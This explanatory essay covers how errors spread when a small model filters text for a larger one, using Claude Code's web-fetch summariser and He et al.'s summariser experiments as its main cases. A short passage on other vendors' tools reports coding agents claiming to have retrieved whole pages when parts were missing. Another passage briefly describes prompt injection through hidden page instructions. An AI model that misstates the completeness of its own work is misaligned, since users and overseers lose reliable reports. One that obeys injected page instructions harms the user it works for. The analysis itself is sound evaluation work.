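# How errors spread when a cheap model filters for an expensive one

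## How a cheap model filters for an expensive one

A large language model is a program that takes in and produces text in small units called tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. In many systems built on these models, a small, cheap model goes through the raw material, such as web pages, patient files or log entries. It passes a summary or a selection to a larger, more expensive model, which gives the answer or makes the decision. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (He, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the recurring pattern behind otherwise quite different research assistants and coding agents, and calls the two models the compressor and the predictor.

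The expensive model receives only the evidence that the cheap model passes on. If the cheap model omits a fact or gets one wrong, the final answer can be wrong even if the expensive model reasons well. How often this happens depends a good deal on how the two models are connected.

### Why engineers split the work

People use a cheap model to filter for an expensive one mostly because of price. Anthropic lists Claude Haiku 5.5, its smallest current model, at $0.10 per million input tokens, Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 and Claude Fable 5.2 at $8. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists the company's most capable model at $10. Reading an archive of 10,000 hospital records of 1,000 tokens each costs $40 with Opus 5.5 and $1 with Haiku 5.5. If Haiku reads every record and forwards one in twenty to Opus, Opus reads those for $2, and the whole job costs $3.

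The low Haiku price applies only to prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Launches Claude Haiku 5.5, Cutting The Cost Of Its Smallest Model*, the price is 90 percent lower than the previous Haiku's up to that length and 50 percent lower above it, so a token in a long prompt costs five times as much as a token in a short one. The uses Anthropic markets the model for are largely filtering jobs: summarisation, classification, compaction (shortening a long working history so that a task can continue), and helping its larger models with coding tasks.

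A cheap filter doesn't always produce savings. Some filters select passages of code by running a model to score every candidate, and *Can Vision-Language Models Handle Long-Context Code?* (2026) points out that this scoring becomes a bottleneck as the input grows. *Multi-model inference pipelines*, a handbook page from Modular, which sells software for running models, says that a badly designed pipeline can easily cost more than one big model.

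The other reason is that the archive holds ten million tokens, and GPT-6 Astra accepts at most 922,000 input tokens at once. An engineer could still feed in one record at a time if the question concerns each record separately, but this fails when the answer depends on comparing records.

Performance also drops well before the hard limit, a failure that He and colleagues call "context rot". *Every Edge Needs a Quote* (2026) reports a small measured case from a pipeline that extracts facts about healthcare software from web pages and must back each fact with a quote. The extracting model stitched together 6 in 100 quotes from separate bits of text when it reported one fact per call, and 15 in 100 when it reported four to seven. These figures concern how much the model has to write at once. The pipeline also limits how much the model reads by cutting each page off at 20,000 characters.

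### Three designs

In a *summarising filter*, the cheap model rewrites the source as a shorter text, and the expensive model receives only that text. In He and colleagues' experiments, the cheap model sees the question before it writes, so it can keep what is relevant, but its summary may leave out something that a follow-up question needs. Longer chains put more steps between the source and the final decision. *Semantic Register Compression in Multi-Agent LLM Cascades* (2026) examines a chain in which a "Collector" writes a neutral report on the input, an "Evaluator" writes an assessment of the report, and a "Decider" assigns the final label from the assessment alone.

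A *selecting filter* keeps or drops whole items without rewriting them. The expensive model reads the original of every item that survives and never sees the rest. *Cheap Model → Big Model design*, an informal forum post about content moderation and fraud detection, describes a typical version. A logistic regression, a simple statistical formula that needs kilobytes or at most megabytes of memory, checks every uploaded image for bare skin, and a large neural network then examines only the images it flags. Logistic regression is more accurate than one might expect. The post puts it at 91 percent accuracy on recognising handwritten digits, compared with 98 percent for a rudimentary neural network.

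In a *cascade*, the cheap model settles the cases it is confident about and sends the rest, unaltered, to the expensive model. Modular's handbook describes a small classifier that forwards only difficult requests, and adds that the saving depends on the classifier being reliable. When a filter only selects cases for the expensive model, its errors escape review only if it drops something it should have kept, but in a cascade the cheap model's confident "yes" answers also go unchecked.

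### Three errors, and how far they travel

Suppose the archive contains this (invented) record:

> A 71-year-old woman has pneumonia. She had anaphylaxis after penicillin in 2019. She takes warfarin, and the ward raised the dose from 4 to 5 mg on Tuesday because her blood still clotted too fast. Her chest X-ray showed a possible nodule in the right lung, and a repeat is due in six weeks.

An *omission* is something in the source that the final task needs but the filter's output lacks. If a doctor asks which antibiotic to give, leaving the second sentence out of the summary is an omission. The expensive model may well suggest amoxicillin, which is a penicillin. It is unlikely to detect the gap, because a summary that leaves out the allergy looks the same as a summary of a patient who has none.

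Omissions also tend to follow a pattern. Ordinary software can cause them before any model reads the data. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) describes an agent whose surrounding program trims each tool's output to a fixed size, so what is lost depends on the trimming rule and how the data is arranged. If the rule keeps the beginning, the last fields are lost every time, however important they are. *Can Vision-Language Models Handle Long-Context Code?* shows a filter that selected which code to keep and removed the definition of a component the rest relied on. The remaining code was genuine, but the model completed it wrongly.

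A *false positive* is an irrelevant or harmless item that the filter passes on as relevant or suspicious. A filter that screens for dosing errors might flag this patient because the warfarin dose changed in the middle of the week. The harm depends on the filter's design. A selecting filter passes on the whole record, including the reason for the change, so the expensive model can clear the patient. A summarising filter might pass on only "warfarin dose increased Tuesday, needs review", which leaves out the information the expensive model needs to clear the patient.

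A *distorted summary* is a fluent summary that states something the source does not support, with no sign of doubt. For example, "Chest X-ray shows a nodule in the right lung" leaves out only the word "possible" from the record. An expensive model that relies on this summary may recommend a biopsy when the radiologist wanted a second image.

He et al. sorted the errors of their summarising filters and found that 36.3 percent of the faulty summaries contained a wrong answer, 33.3 percent contained no answer, and 30.4 percent lacked part of what the answer required. By the definitions above, the first group consists mostly of distortions and the other two of omissions, so omissions make up almost two thirds of the total. False positives hardly arise in question answering, where there are no items to flag. The summarisers were open models with up to 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers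 whose count roughly measures a model's size. The larger models they filtered for included GPT-4o and Llama models with up to 405 billion parameters. Newer models have since replaced this generation, and the proportions may have changed.

Not every error does damage. The missing allergy doesn't matter if the doctor is asking about the nodule. The *propagation rate* is the share of the cheap model's errors that remain in the final output or spoil it. This rate depends on both the pipeline and the task, so a filter's rate on one project may not hold on the next.

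How errors spread can be partly predictable. *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026) tested models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, all from one family. Each model read streams of event lines, and a fixed rule computed the result from its readings. The smallest model read 27 percent of the lines correctly, and the two largest read nearly all of them correctly. The study first sorted each model's errors on separate lines by type, such as a dropped line or a reversed decision, then simulated how independent errors at those rates would affect the result. Predicted and observed final errors had a rank correlation of 0.83 over the eight comparisons fixed in advance. The prediction was close to the observed value in 7 of 10 cases, or 9 of 10 after a correction. The experiment did not include an expensive model. The fixed rule treated every reading as correct, so the experiment is a baseline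 for a pipeline in which no later step corrects errors.

### Which model limits the accuracy

Let *p* be the chance that the filter's output is adequate, meaning that it contains what a competent reader needs to reach the right answer. Let *a* be the expensive model's accuracy when the output is adequate and *b* its accuracy when it is not. Every case is one or the other, so

accuracy = *p*·*a* + (1 − *p*)·*b*.

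With *p* = 0.8, *a* = 0.95 and *b* = 0.10, the pipeline is right in 0.76 + 0.02 = 0.78 of cases. If the owner buys a better expensive model and *a* rises to 0.99, that share rises to 0.812. If the owner spends the money on the filter instead and *p* rises to 0.9, it rises to 0.865. Even a flawless expensive model, with *a* = 1, would reach only 0.82, because a fifth of cases would still have inadequate input.

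Raising *b*, the neglected number, from 0.10 to 0.50 gives 0.86, about as much as the better filter does. An expensive model can reach this higher *b* if it detects that something is missing and goes back to the source, or if it can answer without the missing material.

An owner can also use the identity to decide when to leave the filter out. If the expensive model has accuracy *d* when it reads the whole source itself, the pipeline is more accurate only if *p* exceeds (*d* − *b*)/(*a* − *b*). For *d* = 0.85, the threshold is about 0.88, and the *p* of the filter above is too low. On sources so long that the expensive model's accuracy alone is only 0.70, the threshold drops to about 0.71 and the same filter improves accuracy.

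Someone has to judge adequacy without looking at the final answer, otherwise *p* and *a* are defined in terms of each other. Also, *a* may fall as *p* rises, because the cases that a better filter rescues are probably the harder ones, on which the expensive model does less well even with good input. The 0.865 figure is therefore likely to be a little too high.

### The recall ceiling

Accuracy is nearly useless when the items sought are rare. If 20 of the 10,000 records in the archive are anomalies, a system that never flags anything is 99.8 percent accurate. Recall and precision are more useful measures. *Recall* is the share of relevant items that a stage, or the whole pipeline, finds. *Precision* is the share of the items a stage flags that are relevant.

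For example, a selecting filter with a recall of 0.90 that wrongly passes 5 percent of normal records would pass 18 of the archive's 20 anomalies and 499 of its 9,980 normal records. The expensive model has a recall of 0.95 and wrongly flags 2 percent of normal records. It would find about 17 anomalies in the 517 records it receives and raise about 10 false alarms. Without the filter, it would read all 10,000 records, find 19 anomalies and raise about 200 false alarms.

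The filter lowers recall from 0.95 to about 0.86 and raises precision from 9 percent to 63 percent. Because the filter dropped two anomalies, even a perfect expensive model would find only 18 of the 20. This limit is the *recall ceiling*. When nobody rechecks the items the filter drops, the pipeline's recall cannot exceed the filter's.

The gain in precision depends on the assumption that the expensive model flags 2 percent of the normal records it receives, the same rate as in the archive at large. But the 499 normal records it receives are not a random sample. The cheap model flagged all of them, and whatever caused those errors (an odd abbreviation, say, or a rare but harmless drug combination) may cause the expensive model to make them too. If it flags 30 percent of these records, it raises 150 false alarms, and precision falls to 10 percent, hardly better than with no filter. The expensive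 model is no less accurate than before, since it would still raise about 200 false alarms over the whole archive, but 150 of them are among the records the filter lets through.

| Set-up | Records the expensive model reads | Anomalies found | False alarms | Precision | Cost of reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive model alone | 10,000 | 19 | 200 | 9% | $40 |
| With filter, separate mistakes | 517 | 17 | 10 | 63% | $3 |
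| With filter, shared mistakes | 517 | 17 | 150 | 10% | $3 |
| With looser filter, separate mistakes | 3,014 | 19 | 60 | 24% | $13 |

The costs use the Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5.5 input prices above. The looser filter in the last row has a recall of 0.99 and passes 30 percent of normal records. It recovers nearly all the lost anomalies at a third of the cost of using the expensive model alone.

*Cheap Model → Big Model design* recommends this kind of loosening. It argues that a missed item is lost for good, while a false positive only uses extra computing time because the big model can reject it. The claim about missed items is true of any filter whose dropped items nobody revisits, but the claim about false positives holds only if the two models make separate mistakes, and in the third row of the table they don't.

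There is evidence that models often err on the same items, but also some evidence that they don't. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) built automatic checks from the mistakes that a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model made when writing MLIR, a specialised programming language. The checks caught 84.8 percent of that model's bad outputs, but only 11.8 percent of the 7-billion version's and 23.1 percent of the 1.5-billion version's. Writing code is very different from judging hospital records, so this result is only a reason to measure the overlap in errors in a given pipeline rather than assume it.

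One mild benefit of shared mistakes is that the pipeline misses fewer anomalies in total. If the single anomaly that the expensive model would have missed is among the two that the filter drops, the pipeline finds 18 instead of 17.

### What no filter can add

Behind all of this stands a theorem from information theory, the *data processing inequality*. Write *Y* for the correct answer, *X* for the source and *Z* for the filter's output. The mutual information *I*(*Y*; *X*) measures how much knowing *X* reduces uncertainty about *Y*, on average. If the filter produces *Z* from *X* alone, perhaps with some randomness, then

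*I*(*Y*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*Y*; *X*).

Processing the source cannot add information about the answer that the source did not already contain. If the filter keeps everything that bears on the answer, dropping irrelevant text loses none of that information.

Tran and Kiela (2026) show in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* that the lowest error rate achievable from the full source is never higher than the lowest achievable from a filter's summary of it. A reader with the full source can run the same filter and then apply whatever method the pipeline uses to answer from the summary. This produces exactly as many errors as the pipeline, and the reader may also have a better method available.

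This result applies to the best possible reader, which real models are not, so it doesn't prove that filtering must hurt their accuracy. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) calls the inequality "a foundational starting point, not a method-selection theorem", which seems right.

One is that the expensive model has knowledge of its own. The inequality compares what the source and the summary reveal about the answer, whereas the model combines the summary with everything it learned in training. A summary that says only "on warfarin" can be enough for a warning about an interacting antibiotic, because the model knows the interaction without any help from the record. (Background knowledge would help a reader of the full source as well, so the comparison between the two readers stands.)

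The designer may also let the expensive model re-read the source. It then has both *X* and *Z*, so in principle nothing is lost. Re-reading uses some of the tokens the filter was meant to save, but this is tolerable if the model opens only the passages there is reason to doubt.

A model may use a short text better than a long one. Tran and Kiela model this by replacing the full context with a degraded version, the part that a model effectively uses when the input is long or noisy. The theorem ranks the full context above the summary, but a good summary can still be better than the degraded context. *PACE* (2026) names two conditions under which Tran and Kiela's bound applies in practice. The total number of reasoning tokens must stay fixed, and the single model's reasoning must not deteriorate over longer inputs. The second condition often fails in the situations people build filters for.

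Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer a measure that fits limited readers. Fix a family *V* of models that the reader can use. Let *H*<sub>V</sub>(*Y* | *X*) be the smallest average prediction loss that any model in the family achieves when it predicts *Y* from *X*, and *H*<sub>V</sub>(*Y* | ∅) the smallest loss without *X*. The usable information is the difference,

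*I*<sub>V</sub>(*X* → *Y*) = *H*<sub>V</sub>(*Y* | ∅) − *H*<sub>V</sub>(*Y* | *X*).

If the family contains every possible model, this is ordinary mutual information and the inequality holds. If the family is limited, processing can raise it. Their example is an encrypted message. In principle it carries as much information as the plain text, but a reader who cannot break the code gets almost nothing from it until someone decrypts it. A long file poses a milder version of the same problem. In He and colleagues' test on clinical records, GPT-4o did 4 percentage points better with summaries from models of 7 to 8 billion parameters than with the records themselves.

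Mutual information can make a filter look better than it is, especially when the filter's main fault is distorting the summary, because it measures what an ideal reader could recover rather than what a real one does. *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* notes that systematic reading errors can be inverted. If a cheap model always swapped "approved" and "refused", its output would have lost no information, because a reader who knew about the swap could reverse it. An expensive model that doesn't know about it will get every such case wrong.

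## A coding agent that reads web pages through a small model

In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a Claude model edits files, runs commands and looks things up while it works on someone's software. Its web search returns only titles and addresses. To read a page, the model calls a tool named WebFetch, which normally filters the page and returns a summary.

### One request, step by step

Suppose the agent is moving a shop's website to version 4 of an imaginary payments library and has to find out how to set a timeout. The main model, which is the expensive one, has not seen the page of the library's manual. It gives WebFetch the page's address and the question "How do I set the request timeout in version 4?"

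Claude Code's fetch tool downloads a web page and converts it to Markdown, which is plain text with simple marks for headings and links. It reads up to 100,000 characters per call. According to Anthropic, for most fetches a separate model call then applies the question to that text, and the main model receives only the result. Anthropic calls the tool "lossy by design".

*Inside Claude Code's Web Tools* (Shilkov, 2025) reproduces the prompt that the small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, received at the time, recorded by watching Claude Code run. The prompt contained the page, the question and a request for a concise answer "based only on the content above". Haiku had to keep every quote under 125 characters and paraphrase the rest, with a loosely worded exception for open-source software. The main model would therefore usually get Haiku's paraphrase of any long warning on the page.

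The model that reads the pages may not always be small any more. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Tools reference* described it as "a small, fast model", but by late October Anthropic had changed the wording to "a separate model call". In its release notes for 14 October, Anthropic (2026) distinguishes page reads that run on "the caller's own model" from those that run on the small one. So in some sessions the same model probably handles both stages, and WebFetch then saves room in the conversation but little or no money on the reading. Anthropic does not explain there when each applies.

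Anthropic's documentation also doesn't list which pages skip the extra call to the small model. According to *Agent platform comparisons*, a third-party table of fetch tools, the main model gets the text itself if a trusted site serves it as Markdown and it is shorter than 100,000 characters. The evidence is thin, but the rule fits two things that Anthropic documents. WebFetch asks servers for Markdown in preference to HTML, and it has a built-in list of documentation sites that it may read without asking the user.

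### Three ways to lose a sentence

Suppose the manual explains timeouts, but the main model receives the reply "The page does not mention a timeout setting." The explanation could have been lost at any of three steps.

The page's content may never have loaded. Many sites send a nearly empty page and fill it in with JavaScript, code that runs in the visitor's browser, so a tool that doesn't run the code misses most of the content. Agent Ecosystem Testing's *Key Findings for Claude’s Web Fetch Tool, Claude-interpreted* records an example from a different Anthropic tool, which developers call from their own programs. A long tutorial came back as a title, a preview notice and a menu placeholder, without any of the instructions for Python, Java and other languages. In Claude Code before version 2.1.212, if Anthropic's servers were overloaded during the extraction step, the main model could also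 receive the error message as if it were the page's content.

The sentence may also lie beyond the length limit. Menus and other clutter can use up a good part of a 100,000-character limit (about 25,000 tokens, going by Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, the manual for the developers' version). In one test of the developer tool with a limit of 5,000 tokens, the text ended in the middle of a navigation link, before the tutorial had begun.

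Until recently, Claude Code seems to have made this cut silently. Shilkov did see a warning on shortened pages in 2025, but the program apparently attached it to the text sent to Haiku, which could leave the warning out of its answer. Since version 2.1.290, from early October 2026, the result includes how much of a long page went unread, so the main model can fetch the next part. Claude Code was already stricter with files on the user's own computer. If a file is too long, the main model gets the first part under a "PARTIAL view" notice. When Claude Code requires the model to read a file before editing it, this partial view doesn't count.

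Finally, the small model may have received the sentence but left it out. Such omissions are the most common fault in He and colleagues' summaries.

The three losses need different remedies. Anthropic suggests that users have Claude ask a more specific question or download the unprocessed page with curl, a standard command-line program.

| Where the sentence went missing | Ask a more specific question | Fetch the next part | Download with curl |
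|---|---|---|---|
| It never loaded | No help | No help | Helps only if the text is somewhere in the raw HTML |
| It lies beyond the length limit | No help | Helps | Helps |
| The small model left it out | Often helps | No help | Helps |

Downloading a page with curl also avoids filling the main model's context. When a successful command produces too much output, Claude Code saves the output to a file and gives the main model a short preview and the file's path, so the model can search the file.

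### What the independent tests found

In the best example of a filter failing completely, Dachary Carey asked Claude Code in an ordinary chat to fetch pages and report what it got. Agent Ecosystem Testing's *Methodology* reports that the small model, again Claude 3.5 Haiku, received only CSS, the code that sets a page's fonts and layout.

The test was very informal. Carey learned what Haiku had seen only through the main model's account of Haiku's answer. Anthropic has since replaced Haiku 3.5. The case is good evidence that such a failure can happen, but it doesn't show how often.

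Agent Ecosystem Testing then ran scripts on the developers' tool, in which one Claude model reads the page without a small model filtering it first. One script asked the model to describe what it had received, and another measured the raw text with ordinary code. Agent Ecosystem Testing's *Claude-interpreted vs Raw* reports that the model gave one page's length as 13,700 to 14,200 characters, while the code counted 25,925. In another test, the text stopped at 20,696 characters although the tester had set no limit. The model attributed the missing material to JavaScript. The page did depend on JavaScript, but a length limit had also removed text, which the model did not detect.

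These tests cover only a few documentation pages, but this model confused two kinds of loss even though it had the text itself in its context. The main model in Claude Code has only an answer about the text, so I expect it to do no better without an explicit notice.

Other products have similar trouble. Agent Ecosystem Testing's *Platform Comparisons* covers six of them and notes that agents sometimes report a page as complete when parts are missing. Windsurf Cascade, another coding agent, splits a page into chunks and shows its model an index with summaries, and the model chooses which chunks to open. Its agents often opened every chunk when there were fewer than about 14 and only a small sample when there were 50 or more, yet they often claimed to have retrieved the whole page. Most of these vendors publish little about how their tools process a page, so the testers inferred much of this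 from the output.

### "The page does not mention it"

When the small model reports no timeout setting, it may be right about the text it received, but the main model treats the report as true of the whole page. If the setting is at character 130,000, beyond the text the small model received, the main model ends up wrong about the page even though the small model made no mistake. Anthropic warns of a related problem, that "doesn't mention" may only mean the question didn't cover the topic.

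A positive answer is easier to check than a negative one. If the small model quotes a line about timeouts, a program can search the page for that line. But if the model says the page doesn't mention timeouts, checking means going through the whole page again, which the filter was meant to avoid.

How much a denial proves also depends on why the agent opened the page. Let π be the chance, before the fetch, that the page covers the topic, and *r* the chance that WebFetch reports the topic if the page covers it. If the small model never invents a mention, then after a denial the chance that the page covers the topic after all is

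π(1 − *r*) / (1 − π*r*).

With *r* = 0.9 and a page picked almost at random, say π = 0.2, this is about 2 percent, and the agent can safely move on. But an agent usually opens a manual because it expects to find the answer there. With π = 0.8 the chance is 29 percent, and if the length limit or missing JavaScript pulls *r* down to 0.5, it is 67 percent. The denial is then more likely wrong than right. (The inputs are made up, since nobody seems to have measured *r* for WebFetch.)

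The agent may then write its own timeout code, or tell the user that the library has no such setting. The mistake may go unnoticed in later work, because the agent's timeout code can run well.

Ordinary software can also wrongly report that something is absent. Before version 2.1.208, Claude Code's text-search tool returned "No files found" when it rejected a badly formed search pattern, even if the text was in the files. Anthropic made the tool return an error instead. This was possible because the program can detect whether its search ran, whereas a small model that overlooks a sentence has no similar signal to report.

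### The question comes before the reading

The main model writes its question before any model has read the page, so the question covers only what the main model already has reason to look for. For example, the question might be which setting controls the timeout, and the manual might include a boxed note that version 4 ignores the timeout when automatic retries are on. The small model correctly gives the name of the setting but leaves out the note because the question didn't cover it. A programmer scrolling through the manual would probably have seen it.

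A second question would reveal the box, but the first answer gives the main model no reason to ask one. This is awkward for a research tool because the facts that would most change the agent's plan, such as a security notice or a feature the library is about to drop, are often ones it had no reason to ask about.

It helps if the agent asks broader questions, such as how to set the timeout and what warnings, exceptions and version limits the page gives for it. Claude Code keeps each page for 15 minutes by default, so a follow-up within that time needs another model call but no new download. But a question broad enough to catch everything would amount to asking for the whole page.

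### Why build it this way

At Anthropic's prices, reading a 25,000-token page with Opus 5.5 would cost 10 cents. Having Haiku 5.5 read the page and write a 300-token answer for Opus to read would cost less than half a cent in total. If Opus read the page directly, the page would also stay in the conversation, which Claude Code sends again with every further step. At the reduced price for repeated text, resending the page over twenty more steps would cost another 10 cents.

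Saving room in the context was probably a stronger reason for filtering pages in 2025 than it is now. A page of that size takes up an eighth of a 200,000-token window but only a fortieth of Opus 5.5's million-token window. But context rot is still a reason to keep long pages out.

Shilkov speculates that the filter also offers some protection against prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in a page for a model to carry out. The attacker would have to trick Haiku first and then trick the main model through Haiku's paraphrase. He adds that this is "not bulletproof". One reason for caution is that the instructions he published have Haiku answer from the page without warning it to ignore commands there. A paraphrase also doesn't protect against false information. If the page recommends a malicious package, a faithful summary will too.

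Reading web pages through a small model seems a good tradeoff when the agent is looking up one fact on a page that probably has it, but it is a poor one when the agent has to establish that something is absent or needs the exact wording of a specification.

### Putting the page in front of the main model

The developers' fetch tool puts the page text straight into the main model's context, so no small model can omit or distort any of it. Agent Ecosystem Testing could not reproduce Carey's CSS problem with this tool. A developer can also switch on citations, which give the exact position of each cited passage in the fetched text, so a program can check them. However, the main model has to read all the fetched text, which costs more, and the tool can still miss text because of JavaScript or a length limit.

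Newer versions offer an intermediate option, which Anthropic calls dynamic filtering. The main model writes a short program that picks out the relevant parts of the page, and only those parts enter the model's context. For the timeout question, the program might keep every section that contains the word "timeout". The program is a selecting filter as long as it only copies passages.

The filtering program can still drop the wrong things. If it keeps only sections that contain the word "timeout", it will drop a section that uses only the word "deadline". And if the main model writes the program before reading any of the page, the filter again depends on a guess about what the page contains. But the main model has the exact rule it applied. "No section contains the word 'timeout'" is a narrower claim than "the page does not mention timeouts", and the obvious next step is to search for another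 word. Anthropic says that dynamic filtering saves tokens "while maintaining response quality", but the tool's manual gives no figures for either.

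## Small summarisers paired with large question-answerers

Anthropic's documentation doesn't show whether Claude Code answers better from a whole page or from a summary of it. He et al., at Stanford, compared the two using other models. They paired summarisers of many sizes with answering models of many sizes and measured each pair's accuracy.

### How the test worked

The researchers used five collections of text. LongHealth contains invented clinical records for 20 patients, with 5,000 to 7,000 words and 20 questions per patient. FinanceBench has questions about company filings, and QASPER has questions about research papers. GPT-4o-mini wrote the questions for the other two, WildChat (chat logs) and FineWeb (web pages).

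In most of the tests, the small model received a text and a question, and was told to keep only what the question required without answering it. The small models were Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. A second model then answered from the summary alone. This was usually GPT-4o, a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, or a Llama model with up to 405 billion. GPT-4o-mini marked the answers against a key. The researchers ran most experiments five times with different random seeds.

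The FinanceBench test was easier than real work on filings because the researchers cut each filing down to 21,500 tokens around the passage that held the answer. In practice, a filter has to find that passage in a whole filing, which averages about 120,000 tokens.

### Which model to enlarge

On LongHealth, replacing a Qwen summariser of 1.5 billion parameters with one of 7 billion raised accuracy by 60 percent. Enlarging the answering model from 70 to 405 billion parameters raised it by 12 percent at most. Both figures are relative, so a rise from 40 to 64 correct answers in 100 would count as 60 percent. The Llama and Qwen summarisers together gave these results:

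| Comparison | LongHealth | FinanceBench |
|---|---|---|
| Summariser of 7–8 billion parameters instead of 1–1.5 billion | Up to 3.1 times as accurate | Up to 2.6 times as accurate |
| Answering model of 405 billion instead of 70 billion | At most 12% more accurate | At most 1% more accurate |
| GPT-4o with summaries from a 7–8 billion model, compared with GPT-4o reading the text | 4 points higher | 97% of its accuracy |

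He and colleagues conclude that developers should put computing power into the summariser first. But their comparison starts with a summariser of 1.5 billion parameters, which can barely do its job, and an answering model of 70 billion, which is already good at its own. When the researchers started with an answering model of only 1 billion parameters, enlarging it also helped, until the gains levelled off somewhere between 8 and 70 billion. This suggests that a tiny model is a bottleneck at either stage, so an owner whose filter is already a capable small model, as Haiku 5.5 presumably is, shouldn't expect another 60 percent gain from a bigger one.

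The summariser's model family mattered even more than its size. Qwen summarisers did better than Llama ones, and answering models did no better when the summaries came from their own family.

Larger summarisers also wrote shorter summaries, in some cases 4.6 times shorter. The researchers therefore calculate that the 7-billion Qwen model needs only 1.3 percent more computation per summary than the 1.5-billion one. However, their estimate multiplies a model's size by the number of tokens it writes, which leaves out the tokens it reads. Reading accounts for most of a filter's computation, and the larger model needs nearly five times as much to read a LongHealth record of 7,000 to 9,000 tokens. Anyone who pays by the token for a hosted model also pays for what it reads, so the 1.3 percent figure considerably understates the extra cost of the larger summariser.

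The researchers also asked for summaries of three, six or nine sentences, and accuracy hardly changed. This suggests that the small models left facts out mostly because they failed to identify them as important, not because they ran out of room. If so, allowing longer summaries won't fix the omissions by itself.

### From a faulty summary to a wrong answer

About a third of the faulty summaries contain a wrong answer, another third contain no answer, and the rest lack some necessary detail. He and colleagues don't report how often the answering model recovered from each fault, but they give one example of each with the resulting answer.

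| Question | Fault in the summary | Final answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did doctors first diagnose Mr Fisher's heart disease? | It gives October 1995, during a kidney biopsy | October 1995 | 1989 |
| What heart procedure did Mr Fisher have in May 1995? | It covers only a hospital stay in 2020 | None | Balloon angioplasty with a stent |
| Where did Mrs Done have metastases? | It names two sites and otherwise mentions only "multiple metastases" | The two sites "and multiple unspecified locations" | Brain, lungs, liver, heart, lymph nodes, muscles and bone |

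The answering model repeated the wrong date from the summary, even though the summary contained a clue to the error, since a kidney biopsy can't reveal coronary artery disease.

In the last example, a doctor can at least see that something is missing. The answer "None" is more dangerous because it could mean either that the summary has no information on a procedure or that Mr Fisher never had one. The printed instructions don't tell the answering model to distinguish the two. A developer could add a separate reply for "the summary doesn't cover this" and have it trigger a second look at the record.

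Such a reply would catch only some omissions. The question about May 1995 mentions what the summary lacks, so a careful model can notice the gap. But a question about which antibiotic to give contains no hint that the summary left out a penicillin allergy. Benchmark questions are usually about one particular fact, which makes omissions easier to detect than in much practical work.

### Scoring a summary without an answer key

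Counting correct answers requires questions with known answers, and many owners have none for their own documents. He et al. therefore propose a score that needs only the documents, the summaries and the probabilities a language model assigns to text. The score estimates the mutual information between a document and its summary, on the idea that an informative summary is unlikely to have come from any other document.

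The calculation goes as follows:

1. Take *N* documents and have the cheap model write several summaries of each.
2. For each summary, work out how probable that exact text was, given its own document. A language model assigns a probability to every next token, and the product of these is the probability of the whole text.
3. Work out the same probability given each of the other documents, and average all *N* values, including the one from step 2.
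4. Divide the probability from step 2 by this average and take the logarithm.
5. Average the result over all the summaries.

In symbols, a summary *z* of document *x<sub>i</sub>* scores

log<sub>2</sub> [ *p*(*z* | *x<sub>i</sub>*) / ( (1/*N*) Σ<sub>*l*</sub> *p*(*z* | *x<sub>l</sub>*) ) ].

If the cheap model wrote its summary for a particular question, every probability is also conditional on that question.

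Suppose there are four patient records. One summary mentions anaphylaxis in 2019 and a warfarin dose of 5 mg, and is likely only under the first record. If its probability under that record is *q*, its average probability over the four records is *q*/4. The ratio of the first to the second is 4, so the summary scores log<sub>2</sub> 4 = 2 bits, the information needed to pick one record out of four. Another summary reads "The patient is in hospital and receiving treatment", which is equally likely under all four records, so the ratio is 1 and the score is 0. A summary that fits two of the records equally well, and the other two not at all, scores 1 bit.

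No summary can score more than log *N*, because the average always includes the summary's own document, so it can't fall below 1/*N* of that document's probability. With the 20 documents the researchers drew from LongHealth, the maximum is about 4.3 bits, however much the summary contains.

Models of 1 to 3 billion parameters sometimes gave high probabilities to nonsense, so the researchers mostly used a model of 7 to 8 billion parameters from a different family to calculate the probabilities. Changing this second model moved all the scores up or down together, but larger summarisers still scored higher.

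### What the score misses

The score measures how well a summary identifies its document, so once the summary has done that, further facts add almost nothing. Suppose a summary gives the patient's name and date of birth, and this makes the summary a million times less likely under each of the other three records than under the patient's own. It already scores within about four millionths of a bit of the 2-bit maximum. Adding the one abnormal blood result can raise the score by no more than that, even though in a search for anomalies that result may be the only thing in the record that matters.

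A name that appears in the question no longer affects the score, because every probability already takes it into account, but an admission date or an unusual drug identifies the patient just as well. The faulty summary of Mr Fisher's 2020 stay gives exact dates, a procedure and two drugs, so it would presumably score close to the maximum, even though it led to the answer "None". The summary with the wrong date would presumably also score close to the maximum, because it describes his kidney biopsy in detail.

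In the researchers' own results, the largest Qwen and Gemma summarisers reached this ceiling on LongHealth, and models of 3 billion parameters were enough to reach it on FinanceBench. He et al. saw this mostly in collections of very varied documents, which are easy to tell apart.

A stricter version would compare each record with a copy that differs only in the fact of interest. If the record contains an abnormal result and the copy a normal one, a summary that omits the result is about equally likely under both and scores close to 0. But the owner must decide beforehand which facts to test, which makes the method less appealing as a general measure.

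The best evidence for the original score is a correlation of −0.84 with perplexity, on questions about FineWeb pages. Perplexity falls as a language model assigns more probability to the correct answer, so lower is better. But larger summarisers tend to be better in many ways at once, so many other measures that rise with size would probably correlate with perplexity too. The score looks useful for choosing between summarisers when there are no labelled examples, but it is a poor guide to whether a particular summary is reliable.

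He and colleagues go on to draw rate-distortion curves, which engineers use to show how much accuracy a given amount of compression costs. The rate *R* is the score divided by the summary's length in tokens, and the distortion *D* is the share of wrong answers. They fit the curve

*D* = *C*·e<sup>−*bR*</sup> + *D*<sub>0</sub>,

where *D*<sub>0</sub> is the error that would remain however informative each token became, *C* is the additional error at a rate of zero, and *b* sets how quickly it falls. Answering models beyond 70 billion parameters hardly lower the curve, which agrees with the direct comparison.

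The curve is more a convenient description than a law. The researchers borrowed its form from the theory of Gaussian signals and acknowledge that language doesn't follow that theory. Most summariser families had only three sizes, and a formula with three adjustable constants can easily fit three falling averages. Also, once the score reaches its ceiling, *R* equals log *N* divided by the length, so a model can raise its rate only by writing less.

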